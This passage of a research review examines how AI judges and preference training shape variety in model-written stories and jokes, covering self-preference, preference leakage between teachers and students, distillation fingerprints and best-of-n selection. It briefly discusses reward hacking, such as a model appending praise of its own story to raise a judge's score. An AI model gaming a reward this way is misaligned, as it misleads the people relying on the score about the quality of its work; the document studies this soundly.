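The small trained model's lead over two Gemini models did not hold up with another judge. In pairwise comparisons on the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash ranked the trained model third of 14, above Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash itself. The researchers argue that this rules out self-preference, but it doesn't rule out overfitting, since a model trained on Gemini 3 Flash's scores should do especially well with that judge. GPT-5.4 scored the stories individually and put the trained model below both Gemini models, at 70.3 against 73.8 and 75.0. The different scoring methods, as well as the judges' tastes, may explain the discrepancy.

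### Why the three outcomes need separate tests

Suppose that before training, a model writes four different stories about a clock, each containing a contradiction. Training could change them in any of the following ways, which are all invented examples.

| Change during training | Judge's score | Readers' opinion | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model removes the contradictions and keeps all four plots | Higher | Higher | The same |
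| It adds a note after each story praising its emotional depth | Higher | Lower | The same |
| It tells only the story about Ines, which is no better or worse than the others | The same | The same | Lower |

The first row shows only better writing, the second only reward hacking and the third only narrowing. The simplest real example of narrowing alone comes from outside fiction. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded models equally for choosing 1 or 2, and the models usually settled on one number without exploiting the reward or improving.

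The self-explanations in Jia and colleagues' experiment show how reward hacking could occur without making stories less varied, since a model can praise any story without changing its plot. It is unknown whether the stories in that run stayed varied.

A proven case of better fiction with no loss of variety is harder to find. Rajendhran and colleagues' model comes closest on quality, because readers preferred it and GPT-5.4 rated it more coherent, but the experiment didn't measure variety. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, which comes closest on variety, the average reward rose while the number of distinct kinds of answer hardly changed, but the experiment relied on a reward model to score quality.

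These outcomes can occur together. An AI judge strongly preferred stories by Olmo 3's Think model to the base model's, although Think's stories were much more alike. In the galactic run, the benchmark score fell while one theme spread, so hacking and narrowing probably had the same cause. That run is the most direct evidence of narrowing in fiction among these experiments, but its reward came from human votes. The experiments with live AI judges don't yet show whether those judges would narrow fiction more, less or equally.

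Researchers could measure variety with little extra work by calculating a Vendi score from the groups of stories that training already produces.

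## Humour: repeated jokes and judges that disagree with audiences

*AI Humor Generation* (2025) explains that a joke typically sets up an expectation and then breaks it. A listener who already knows the punchline therefore gets much less out of it. Many jokes also depend on knowledge that only one group shares. A judge that scores jokes one at a time has no record of which ones the user has heard before, and an average score doesn't show who would laugh.

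Audiences differ a lot over whether the same material is funny. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), annotators rated tweets mixing Hindi and English that an earlier group had labelled humorous or serious. The second group found only 48% of the "humorous" tweets funny, along with 16% of the "serious" ones. A judge that reproduced the first group's labels perfectly would therefore misjudge about half of the tweets it labelled humorous if the second group were the audience.

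### Twenty-five jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT between January and March 2023. They used ten wordings of the request, such as "Can you tell me a joke, please?", and started a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes, 917 were versions of the same 25. The most common, told 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. That joke and three others, about a blushing tomato, a sad maths book and untrustworthy atoms, made up about half of the total.

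Counting exact matches would have hidden much of this repetition. The researchers had 348 responses left after removing identical ones, and 128 after also removing opening remarks such as "How about this one". They then had to group different wordings of the same pun by hand, such as two versions of a joke about a bicycle that is "two-tired".

Their counts imply that two users who each asked for one joke would have received the same one at least 7% of the time. Someone who asked for one joke in each of ten conversations would have found, on average, at least three matching pairs. People also tell old jokes when asked for one, and the study did not compare the model with people, but a person can usually remember who has already heard a joke.

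All 25 jokes already existed online. Some of ChatGPT's variations combined two jokes into one that didn't work. In one known joke a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another he puts his watch in the blender because he wants to make time fly. ChatGPT combined these by having him put his money in the blender to make time fly.

OpenAI had trained this version of ChatGPT on human feedback, so the repetition didn't require an AI judge. But the count didn't include jokes from the base model for comparison, so it can't show that human feedback caused the repetition.

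ChatGPT's 91% figure is now more than three years old, but *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) still cites it as evidence that models fall back on a few templates. Newer evidence is less direct. *HumorPlanSearch* (2025), a joke-writing system that uses Llama 3.3 70B by default, discards any joke whose embedding similarity to one it has already kept is 0.75 or more. This removed 18% of jokes on average, but that isn't comparable with the 91% because the system deliberately varies its style.

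Models still tell stock jokes. One sample answer to "Tell me a dad joke" in *Creative Priming* (2026) is the old joke that skeletons don't fight because they don't have the guts. Current models also repeat themselves when asked only to "Write a story", as with the lighthouse stories. They probably repeat jokes too, but measuring how often would require a recount on 2026 models.

### How AI judges compare with audiences

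In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with the funniest phrase from a set of cards. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 4,947 rounds that people had played online, each with ten cards to choose from. The models chose the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, but any two models agreed 21% to 45% of the time.

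The low agreement with people is hard to interpret because the data include only one player's choice per round, so we can't tell how often a second player would have chosen the same joke. Even a program trained on the human choices predicted only about 20% of them. The models may therefore be doing nearly as well as anyone could without knowing the player.

The agreement between models is stronger evidence of a shared taste. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time, and the researchers compared one model's choice in the first order with another's in the second. If two models both tended to pick the third card whatever its text, this comparison would have lowered their agreement. Some of the agreement probably comes from the cards' topics. All the models except GPT-5.2 chose cards about bodies and bodily fluids 31% to 40% of the time, compared with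 21% for people. A developer who replaced one of these four judges with another would probably still reward many of the same jokes.

Fettach and colleagues report that in 2023 Hessel and colleagues found that models were much worse than people at ranking entries to *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest by funniness. A 2024 study of the same contest, led by Jifan Zhang, collected 250 million ratings and found that models' rankings differed systematically from the public's. The models in both studies are now old, but the card-game results suggest that models and audiences still disagree.

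People made the final judgment in the 2026 humour task at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, call the competition MWAHAHA, for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". Systems wrote jokes about a headline or containing particular words, and people chose the funnier of two jokes written to the same instructions. According to the results page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid annotators.

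Tikhonov and Ivanov entered the system that came first in English and Chinese. It generates 50 candidate jokes for each prompt and picks one using a model of human preferences. To build that model, they had an AI system compare jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and dark humour, then estimated from human choices how much each feature mattered. They also tested an AI judge that was simply asked which joke was better. The table shows how often each method predicted human choices.

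| Source of the human choices | Plain AI judge | Preference model trained on the same source | Preference model trained on Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 41% | 83% | 83% |
| Paid assessors | 32% | 64% | 52% |
| Visitors to a joke-comparison website | 37% | 77% | 51% |

The plain judge's results are strangely bad, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. If it really picked the joke that people liked less in two out of three pairs, reversing its verdicts would make it a fairly good judge. The figures may instead count ties or invalid answers as errors, but the paper doesn't explain them.

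The last column is more informative about audiences, and it doesn't depend on the plain judge. A model that predicts Reddit votes correctly 83% of the time does no better than chance, or barely better, with the other two groups. Some of this gap could come from differences between the jokes, since the website compared only machine-written one-liners. Training a judge on human votes evidently helps, but perhaps only for the people who voted and the kind of joke they saw.

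### When every joke scores 70

To be useful as a reward, a judge also has to give different jokes different scores. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tried several scoring methods on sets of jokes about the same headline. In one, the judge rated four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a total out of 100. Of about 12,000 totals, 88.5% were exactly 70, and on 30.8% of the headlines every joke got the same total.

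In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of jokes that all get the same score. If one joke scores 71 and the other seven score 70, dividing by the standard deviation gives the first joke an advantage of about 2.6, which pushes the model strongly towards a joke that the judge scored only one point higher.

Ajayi and Mitra therefore had the judge choose between two jokes at a time. Nine models wrote jokes for 700 prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B judged all 25,200 possible pairings. The researchers then ranked the nine using a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each one's strength from its wins and losses. GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts and won 84% of its comparisons. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with Llama on 83% of the pairings and produced nearly the same ranking.

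Three people also judged 90 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.42 among the people, 0.43 when Llama was included, and 0.51 between the two AI judges. Llama did much better here than the AI judge did in the Tikhonov and Ivanov study. Unlike that study, Ajayi and Mitra had the judge analyse each joke's comic devices and delivery, but 90 pairs are too few to say how much that helped.

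The researchers rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges because each picked its own joke in 87.5% of comparisons. For GPT-5 this is weak evidence of self-preference, because Llama picked GPT-5's jokes almost as often. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, whose jokes won only 63% of comparisons on the same benchmark when Llama was the judge. However, each test included only 40 comparisons of the judge's own jokes, spread over five headlines.

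### Training on a judge's rankings

*HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) is the first study described here that trained a joke-writing model on an AI judge's verdicts. Two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote jokes for 1,200 prompts in the style of six personas, including an absurdist, a cynic and an optimist. This gave 24 jokes per prompt, which Llama 3.3 70B ranked by comparing them in pairs.

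They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the ten highest-ranked jokes for each prompt. DPO and a third method, which they call O-GRPO, both started from the fine-tuned model. DPO used pairs of jokes, one from the top five and one from the bottom five, while O-GRPO used all 24 jokes and gave more weight to higher-ranked ones.

On a benchmark of 400 new prompts, with Llama as the judge, the fine-tuned model was rated 1128 and the DPO model 1124. With Qwen as the judge, DPO was slightly ahead, at 1138 to 1132. Neither difference is statistically significant. O-GRPO did worse, at 1071 with Llama as the judge. Ajayi and Mitra attribute this to a skewed distribution of advantages, but O-GRPO may also have done worse because it kept training the model on jokes from the bottom of the ranking, though with less weight.

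They conclude that the persona-based data matters more than preference optimisation. DPO added nothing measurable, but the evidence that the personas helped is weaker, because none of the 15 models they compared was trained on jokes by the same two teachers without the personas. The fine-tuned model had also learned from the AI judge before DPO, because Llama had chosen its training examples. The experiment therefore compares using a judge's preferences once with using them twice.

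It is also uncertain how well Llama judges these jokes. It agreed with the consensus of three people on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%), which Ajayi and Mitra describe as well above chance. But if chance is 50%, the result is compatible with guessing, because the margin of error runs from about 46% to 71%.

In its comments, the judge marked 65% of losing jokes as clichéd and 85% of winning ones as absurd. Training on its verdicts might therefore steer a model away from the scarecrow joke and towards strange scenarios, though absurdity can become a formula too. The main experiments didn't measure how varied the jokes were, so they don't show whether any of the three methods narrowed the model's humour. They also used a fixed collection of jokes, and no judge scored new ones during training.

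### Stereotypes and the humour score

A humour score can favour content that has little to do with a joke's quality. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 10,000 joke openings from Reddit and had each write five punchlines per opening. A scoring model trained on Reddit votes estimated how funny each joke was, and a separate AI rater labelled how stereotypical and how toxic it was.

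The abstract reports that stereotypical or toxic jokes gained 10% to 21% in mean humour score, but those figures seem to describe the most affected models. Averaged over all six models, the increase was up to 7% for stereotypes and about 6% for toxicity. The analysis used only the highest-scoring of the five punchlines, the one that a system built to pick the funniest joke would show to users.

This doesn't prove that the scorer rewards stereotypes for their own sake. Dogra and colleagues took the neutral openings from jokes with stereotypical content, so a stereotypical punchline may have suited them best. People may also share the preference. In a separate test on satirical headlines by GPT-4, 8 of the 39 headlines that people found funny contained stereotypes (20.5%), compared with 5 of the other 55 (9.1%). With so few headlines, the difference could be due to chance.

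Nobody trained a model against the scorer in this study. If someone did, the effect on the jokes' content would depend on the scorer. In the card game, the five chat models chose cards about identity and demographics 3% to 5% of the time, while people chose them 10% of the time. Two developers trying to make their models funnier with different scorers could therefore push them towards different subjects.

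### Picking the best of fifty

Choosing the top-scored joke from many candidates can reduce variety without any training. Suppose a model has ten jokes about clocks and tells each one 10% of the time. A judge gives each joke a different score from 1 to 10. For each user, the system generates several jokes independently and shows only the highest-scoring one.

If the system generates *n* candidates, the chance that the best one scores *k* or less is (*k*/10)ⁿ, because every candidate has to score *k* or less. The user sees the joke with a score of exactly *k* with probability

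$$\left(\frac{k}{10}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{10}\right)^n$$

The top joke appears 41% of the time with five candidates (1 − 0.9⁵) and 99.5% of the time with 50. The last column of the table assumes that a user asks for a second joke in a new conversation and that a repeat has no value.

| Candidates per request | Average score | Chance that two users get the same joke | Different jokes seen by 100 users | Average value of a user's second joke |
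|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 10% | 10.0 | 4.95 |
| 5 | 8.79 | 27% | 6.6 | 6.22 |
| 50 | 9.99 | 99% | 1.4 | 0.10 |

Increasing the number of candidates from one to five helps even users who come back for a second joke, because better jokes more than make up for the extra repeats. Using 50 instead of five raises the average score by another 1.2 points, so 50 would seem best to anyone who looked only at that score, but it makes the second joke almost worthless.

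The example also assumes that the judge is right. If the joke it scores highest is a pun that half the audience dislikes, those users will still get that pun nearly every time, although the model can produce nine others. Variety falls here because one joke has to rank first. In the earlier calculation with three equally funny coffee jokes, it fell because the judge favoured familiar text, which this judge does not.

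Real systems start with more varied candidates. Tikhonov and Ivanov drew their 50 candidates from three models, used prompts designed to produce unusual associations, and removed near-duplicates before choosing. Another entry in the competition, *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), has a model write 12 candidates and return one. The competition ranked systems using people's votes on pairs of jokes, which rewards a system for the joke it chooses but doesn't directly penalise it for choosing the same joke for everyone.

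Selecting jokes doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can restore variety by showing a different high-scoring candidate each time. Training on the selected jokes would make the loss of variety harder to reverse. Ajayi and Mitra kept ten jokes per prompt for fine-tuning partly because they expected a model trained only on the winning jokes to settle into one style of humour.

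## Shared judges, model-written data or common pretraining

Selecting jokes with a judge can make one developer's model repeat itself, but it doesn't explain why models from different developers make similar choices. In the card game, chat models from five companies agreed with one another much more often than with people. This similarity has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

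| Possible cause | When models should become alike | What they should share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use the same AI judges or preference datasets | Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | Whatever those judges score highly |
| Developers fine-tune on answers by the same few models | Supervised fine-tuning | The quirks of a particular teacher, such as its sentence patterns |
| Pretraining text overlaps | Before any assistant training | Common associations, such as time and rivers |
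| Developers independently choose similar guidelines for assistants | Any stage after pretraining | Tone, layout and manners, but not favourite names or images |

Several causes can affect the same answer. Suppose an assistant responds to the clock prompt with "Certainly! Here's a story about a clock" and then tells the story of Ines. The cheerful opening might come from a guideline about friendliness or from another model's answers. The plot might come from novels in the pretraining text, and a judge that scored it highly might have made it more common.

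### Which models share a judge

Companies with closed models seldom publish their preference data, so the documented overlap is among open models. Much of it comes from *UltraFeedback*, a dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). For each of 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4, the only judge, scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it.

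GPT-4 was itself one of the 17 models. Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family so that good and bad answers would sometimes sound alike, and no one style would become a sign of quality. This makes a crude bias towards one family's style less likely, but GPT-4's preferences could still decide between answers of similar quality.

Other developers reused both the data and the method. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes preference training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback examples for Tulu 2, which is built on Meta's Llama 2. *Tulu 3* (2024) adapted the method for new data, and GPT-4o scored answers for the same four qualities. The new data started from 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o's scoring cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025).

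*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 preference data and three other public datasets as essential building blocks for many open models. Many open models therefore probably learned from the verdicts of one or two OpenAI models. These verdicts are fairly noisy, though. In four of the five datasets, a separate reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs.

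The public datasets are unlikely to be the main reason models give the same one-word answers. If they were, small open models should be the most alike, but in Parikh's census they gave more unusual answers on average than models from the large American laboratories. But some of those unusual answers may be mistakes, and the large laboratories may share judges or data that nobody outside knows about.

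*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also shows that developers can stop using a judge without removing another model's influence. It replaces GPT-4o's scoring with a simpler rule, under which one small model writes every chosen answer and an even smaller one writes every rejected answer. Pairs built this way don't reflect a judge's taste, but their chosen answers all come from one model. Ai2 built many of Olmo 3's pairs in a similar way.

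### The missing experiment on shared judges

The direct test would be to train different base models with one judge and measure whether their prose becomes more alike, but no published experiment seems to have done this. Djuhera and colleagues came close by training eight models on the same preference datasets with the same settings. Two of the models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had also gone through the same supervised fine-tuning. But they compared the models' benchmark scores, not their writing.

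Researchers could still use models trained this way to answer part of the question. They could collect stories from the Llama and Qwen models before and after preference optimisation and check whether the two families' stories became more similar. To find out whether the judge was responsible, they would also need two versions of one dataset, with the same prompts and answers but labels from different judges.

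The result is hard to predict, because in the earlier calculation with puns and absurd jokes, a shared judge made two models more alike only when optimisation was strong. Real judges may also differ more than their makers intend. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had reward models score answers by eight models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly favour answers by the base model they started from. This held even when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

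A laboratory that builds its reward model from its own base model might therefore preserve some of its house style. If several laboratories built their reward models from the same open model, the same bias would push their language models towards a common style. The bias was slight in either case, and *RewardBench 2* doesn't test what happens when a language model is trained against a reward model that has it.

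### Judges that favour their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the base models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three models that had written the answers then judged pairs of the fine-tuned models on their responses to two public sets of questions.

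The preference leakage score measures how much a student model gains from having its own teacher as the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is the average of this percentage gain for the two students.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
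|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two judges are equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama may mean that those two judges are unbiased towards their students, or that the students write too similarly for either judge to favour its own.

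Using a model related to the teacher as the judge, instead of the teacher itself, reduced the bias but didn't always remove it. When Li and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o and Gemini judges, the Mistral students' average bias score was 8.9% with models from the same series and 2.8% with models from older series.

When asked to identify answers by their own students, the judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to identify a student's teacher from among the three was right 82% of the time. So the students had picked up detectable habits, and the judges seem to have rewarded these without recognising them.

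To find out which habits mattered, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers. In this test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting targeted style, to 9.8% when it targeted format, and to 11.2% when it targeted wording. The rewriting itself may have caused part of each drop, since every answer would have picked up some of Qwen's style.

These results suggest that a judge could reinforce what a model has already copied. A developer who fine-tunes a model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o as the judge would probably reward answers that sound like GPT-4o. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the biased verdicts, so their results don't show how large this effect would be.

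One of their tests did compare learning from a model's answers with learning from its judgments. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written examples, then used DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o or by Gemini. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for the students that had imitated the teachers' answers. Imitation evidently passed on much more of each teacher's distinctive traits.

The judges may still have had a considerable effect on the students' writing. GPT-4o and Gemini presumably agreed on many of the pairs, and both students would have learned the same thing from those. Like other tests of self-preference, the leakage score doesn't measure the tastes that judges share, and similarity across laboratories depends on those shared tastes.

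### How students copy a teacher's sentences

The strongest evidence about model-written data concerns sentence patterns. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each word in a model's answers with its part of speech and counted sequences of three to five parts of speech. The counts depend largely on how the model builds its sentences rather than on the subject of the answer. In maths answers, for example, Llama 3.3 often writes numbered headings such as "Step 1", and Qwen3-8B often writes "let me".

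The experiment used 19 small student models for each of two subjects, maths and conversation. Each student started from one of four models by Google, Meta and Alibaba, and learned from the answers of one teacher, either GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-8B. Students reproduced their own teacher's characteristic patterns whichever model they started from. This is causal evidence because the researchers could vary the teacher and the starting model separately.

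Using these patterns, the method identified the right teacher from four candidates for 18 of the 19 maths students and 15 of the 19 conversation students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the method never identified another model as the teacher.

Later training didn't erase the patterns that models learned from their teachers. Jang and colleagues examined 13 series of public checkpoints, each of which included training on a known teacher's answers. In maths, this training moved each model closer to its teacher. Every later checkpoint, including those after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, was still closer to the teacher than the model had been at the start. The researchers also traced all 12 publicly released descendants of two DeepSeek R1 students back to R1. Two laboratories that used the same teacher could therefore share habits even if they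 later used different judges.

Further fine-tuning on other answers can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with these methods. The tests also covered maths and conversation, so they don't show whether students pick up a teacher's plots and recurring images, such as lighthouses, as readily as its headings or its way of introducing a calculation. Finding out would require a similar experiment with stories.

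It is also hard to know how many released models share a teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, describe the ancestry of modern models as deeply entangled. Their method compares a model with an earlier version of itself to see which candidate teacher's answers have become more probable. In tests with known teachers, this was almost always right, but using the model's probabilities without the earlier version was unreliable.

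When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match among the candidates was DeepSeek R1. If QwQ was trained on R1's outputs, the two models whose outputs were used in Olmo 3 Think's SFT are less independent than they appear. The match doesn't prove this, because the real source could be a model that wasn't among the candidates. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in detecting models trained on its outputs.

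### Wording among released models

Similar wording in released models can suggest a shared source without showing what it is. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model rate how closely other models' messages resembled those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in customer-service tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant moderate overlap. Claude Opus 4.1, also made by Anthropic, scored 3.85. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 3.65, the highest among other companies' models. Claude and Kimi often responded to customers with words like "Excellent!" and "Perfect!".

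Yang and colleagues suggest that Kimi inherited these habits from Claude. It might have picked them up by training on Claude's answers or on Claude's text from the web, but Moonshot could also have decided independently that customers like enthusiasm. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

The other models' scores are evidence that assistants don't all share a single voice. GPT-5 scored 2.70 and Gemini 3 Pro 2.60, and 9 of the 16 models from other companies scored below 3. GPT-5 was brief and procedural, while Claude and Kimi were chatty. But each score compares a model only with Claude, so the low-scoring models could still resemble one another. People might also find the differences less noticeable than the Gemini judge's scores suggest.

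### Training on generations of model output

If each model learns from an earlier model's text, losses of variety can add up. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo et al., 2024) reports that linguistic diversity falls over successive rounds of such training. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained this way lose the rarest content of the original distribution, and Parikh notes that this content disappears first.

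Chance alone can remove rare plots from model-written data, though it is very unlikely to remove common ones. If one story in 1,000 is about a town council, a sample of 1,000 stories has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that learns about stories only from a sample with none is unlikely to write one, and so are the models that learn from it.

The usual reply is that developers also train on human text, which limits the loss. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 10% of human stories about clocks are about a council and 90% are about heirs. Suppose also that every model slightly exaggerates the majority plot, raising its odds in the training text to the power 1.2. A model trained on the human stories, where the odds are 9 to 1, then writes about councils 6.7% of the time.

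If each later model trains only on its predecessor's stories, the share of council stories falls to 0.4% by the fifth model. If people write half of the training stories in every round, the share instead levels off at about 4.5%, which is less than half the share in human-written stories.

Li and colleagues found something similar over a single round of real training. The judge's bias towards the student fell roughly in proportion to the share of the teacher's answers they replaced with human-written ones. They found no safe threshold, so even a small share of the teacher's answers seems to produce some bias.

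How well mixing works depends on how reliably developers can find text written by people. If a fifth of the supposedly human stories came from earlier models, the council share would settle lower. This matters especially for pretraining, because developers collect much of the pretraining text from the web, which now includes text written by language models.

Recursive training also doesn't necessarily make different laboratories' models more alike. If two laboratories each trained only on their own models' text, the models would lose different rare plots by chance. They would converge if both exaggerated the same common plot, as in the calculation, or if they learned from each other.

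### What base models have in common

If models from different laboratories share favourites because their pretraining text overlaps, their base models should already share them. Fortier and colleagues found some shared favourites when three base models completed metaphors after the words "Sure! Happy to help." The table gives each model's most common image and its share of the completions.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Olmo 3 7B (Ai2) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
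|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The most common image for doubt is the same in all three models, and so is the most common image for language. Their most common images for hope differ but are all sources of light. None of the models had gone through a separate stage of assistant training, so neither judges nor SFT at that stage can have caused the agreement.

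The models may still have learned these images from assistant output in their pretraining text. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3, which became repetitive with less prompting than the other two models. They suggest it may have been trained on more text in the style of instructions and answers, but they didn't examine its training data.

One of their other tests partly answers the objection. They left out the offer of help and gave the models three familiar metaphors to follow, including "Life is a journey with no final destination." Llama's metaphors for time again clustered around the river and the thief. But the natural continuation of a list of clichés is another cliché, so this test may not show what a model would write by default. Less conventional examples moderately reduced the convergence.

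The researchers also report that, in a preliminary analysis, the frequency of a phrase in pretraining text didn't by itself predict which answers models converged on. So models can't simply be repeating whatever is most common on the web. The context in which a phrase appears might matter more, for example if "doubt is a shadow" turns up mainly in lists of metaphors.

A better test would use a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If it also favoured metaphors of shadows and bridges, human writing would be the likely source. If its metaphors were much more varied, text written by AI assistants would be a likelier source, though the older model's smaller size or weaker training might also explain the difference.

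### How the explanations fit the same facts

No single cause explains all the similarities between models. For one-word answers, Parikh's results suggest that pretraining largely determines which answer is most common and that SFT makes that answer even more common. The models also agree on "oak" far more than people do, so an association learned from human text doesn't fully explain their agreement.

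Other common answers, such as "serendipity" and the name Elara, don't seem to come from pretraining. Model-written examples are a plausible source, but one laboratory's dataset can't explain why models from many laboratories chose "serendipity". Those models might have been trained on similar data or learned from the same teacher model, but nobody has traced the word's origin in enough of them to know.

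Later training can move a model away from the common answers, as it did for DeepSeek's V3.2 and the persona-tuned models in the census, so pretraining doesn't make similarity inevitable either.

Similar guidelines could explain a shared tone better than they explain a shared metaphor. GPT-4 scored responses for UltraFeedback on four qualities, and GPT-4o scored responses for Tülu 3 on the same four, which Tülu 3's developers borrowed from UltraFeedback. None of these qualities concerns rivers or lighthouses, but a developer who rewards helpfulness might well end up with a model that opens with an offer of help. To show that guidelines have an effect of their own, researchers would have to train one base model under two sets of guidelines, with the same teacher and judge. There seems to be no such experiment on style.

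Of the three explanations, model-written data has the strongest causal evidence. When researchers changed the teacher model, the student's sentences changed too, and they have found a teacher's patterns in students built on different base models. This evidence is limited to syntax, mostly in maths and conversation.

The galactic stories show that a reward can spread one theme through a model's fiction, but they come from only one model, and its reward came from human votes. The evidence that a shared judge makes different laboratories' models alike is therefore circumstantial, consisting of tastes that judges have in common and documented overlap in training data.

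The evidence for pretraining is correlational, since no experimenter has changed the pretraining text and checked whether the models' favourites changed too. That may be mostly because pretraining several models on different text costs far more than fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand answers. Model-written data could therefore have the best evidence without being the largest cause.

Even a perfect comparison between judges and model-written data could not fully separate their effects, because a judge may already have shaped the models that wrote the example answers. To detect that influence, researchers would need to train two versions of the model that writes the answers, each with a different judge, and then train a separate student model on each version's answers.

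## What restores variety, and what that shows about the cause

Researchers have tried to make models' output more varied by changing the training objective, the examples, the prompt and how models choose words. Each remedy also tests one part of the system. If variety returns while the judge or reward model stays the same, then variety depends on how training uses the scores as well as on the scores themselves. But a remedy can work without reversing the cause. For example, a bonus for unusual stories would make a model more varied even if SFT had caused the loss of variety.

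### More weight for unusual stories

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, added one factor to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\delta(y_c)\times\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c,y_r)$$

The factor δ measures how unusual the chosen story is. It is the story's average cosine distance from the others written for the same prompt, rescaled so that the most typical story gets 0 and the weights average 1. Suppose three stories about heirs have average distances of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, and a story about a town council has 0.50. The weights are then 0, 0.31, 0.62 and 3.08. The model learns most from pairs where the council story is the chosen one, and nothing from pairs where the most typical heir story is.

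Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 421,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts, treating the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one. They judged quality with a reward model also trained on upvotes, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual upvote scores. By the study's measures, the best Llama model's stories varied in meaning almost as much as people's and were close in quality to those of the best released assistants in the comparison.

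Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries, so they could judge plots but not style. The table shows how often they preferred the weighted model's set, then how often they preferred the other.

| Question | Against GPT-4o | Against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |
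| Which set has the best story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |

Only the comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the new factor. The difference in diversity was statistically significant, but the evaluators' agreement on diversity was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference in quality was not significant.

Every model that Chung and colleagues trained, including the one with ordinary DPO, wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o and the other released assistants. For many of the prompts, the training data included stories by several people. Preference optimisation on human stories and human votes therefore doesn't have to make a model as uniform as GPT-4o.

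Some of the added variety may be of little use. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o wrote about two newly crowned kings, a reluctant heir and a newly promoted manager, all full of doubt. The weighted model wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who meets spirits while diving. The last two seem to have little to do with the prompt, at least in summary.

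### Different pairs for the same loss

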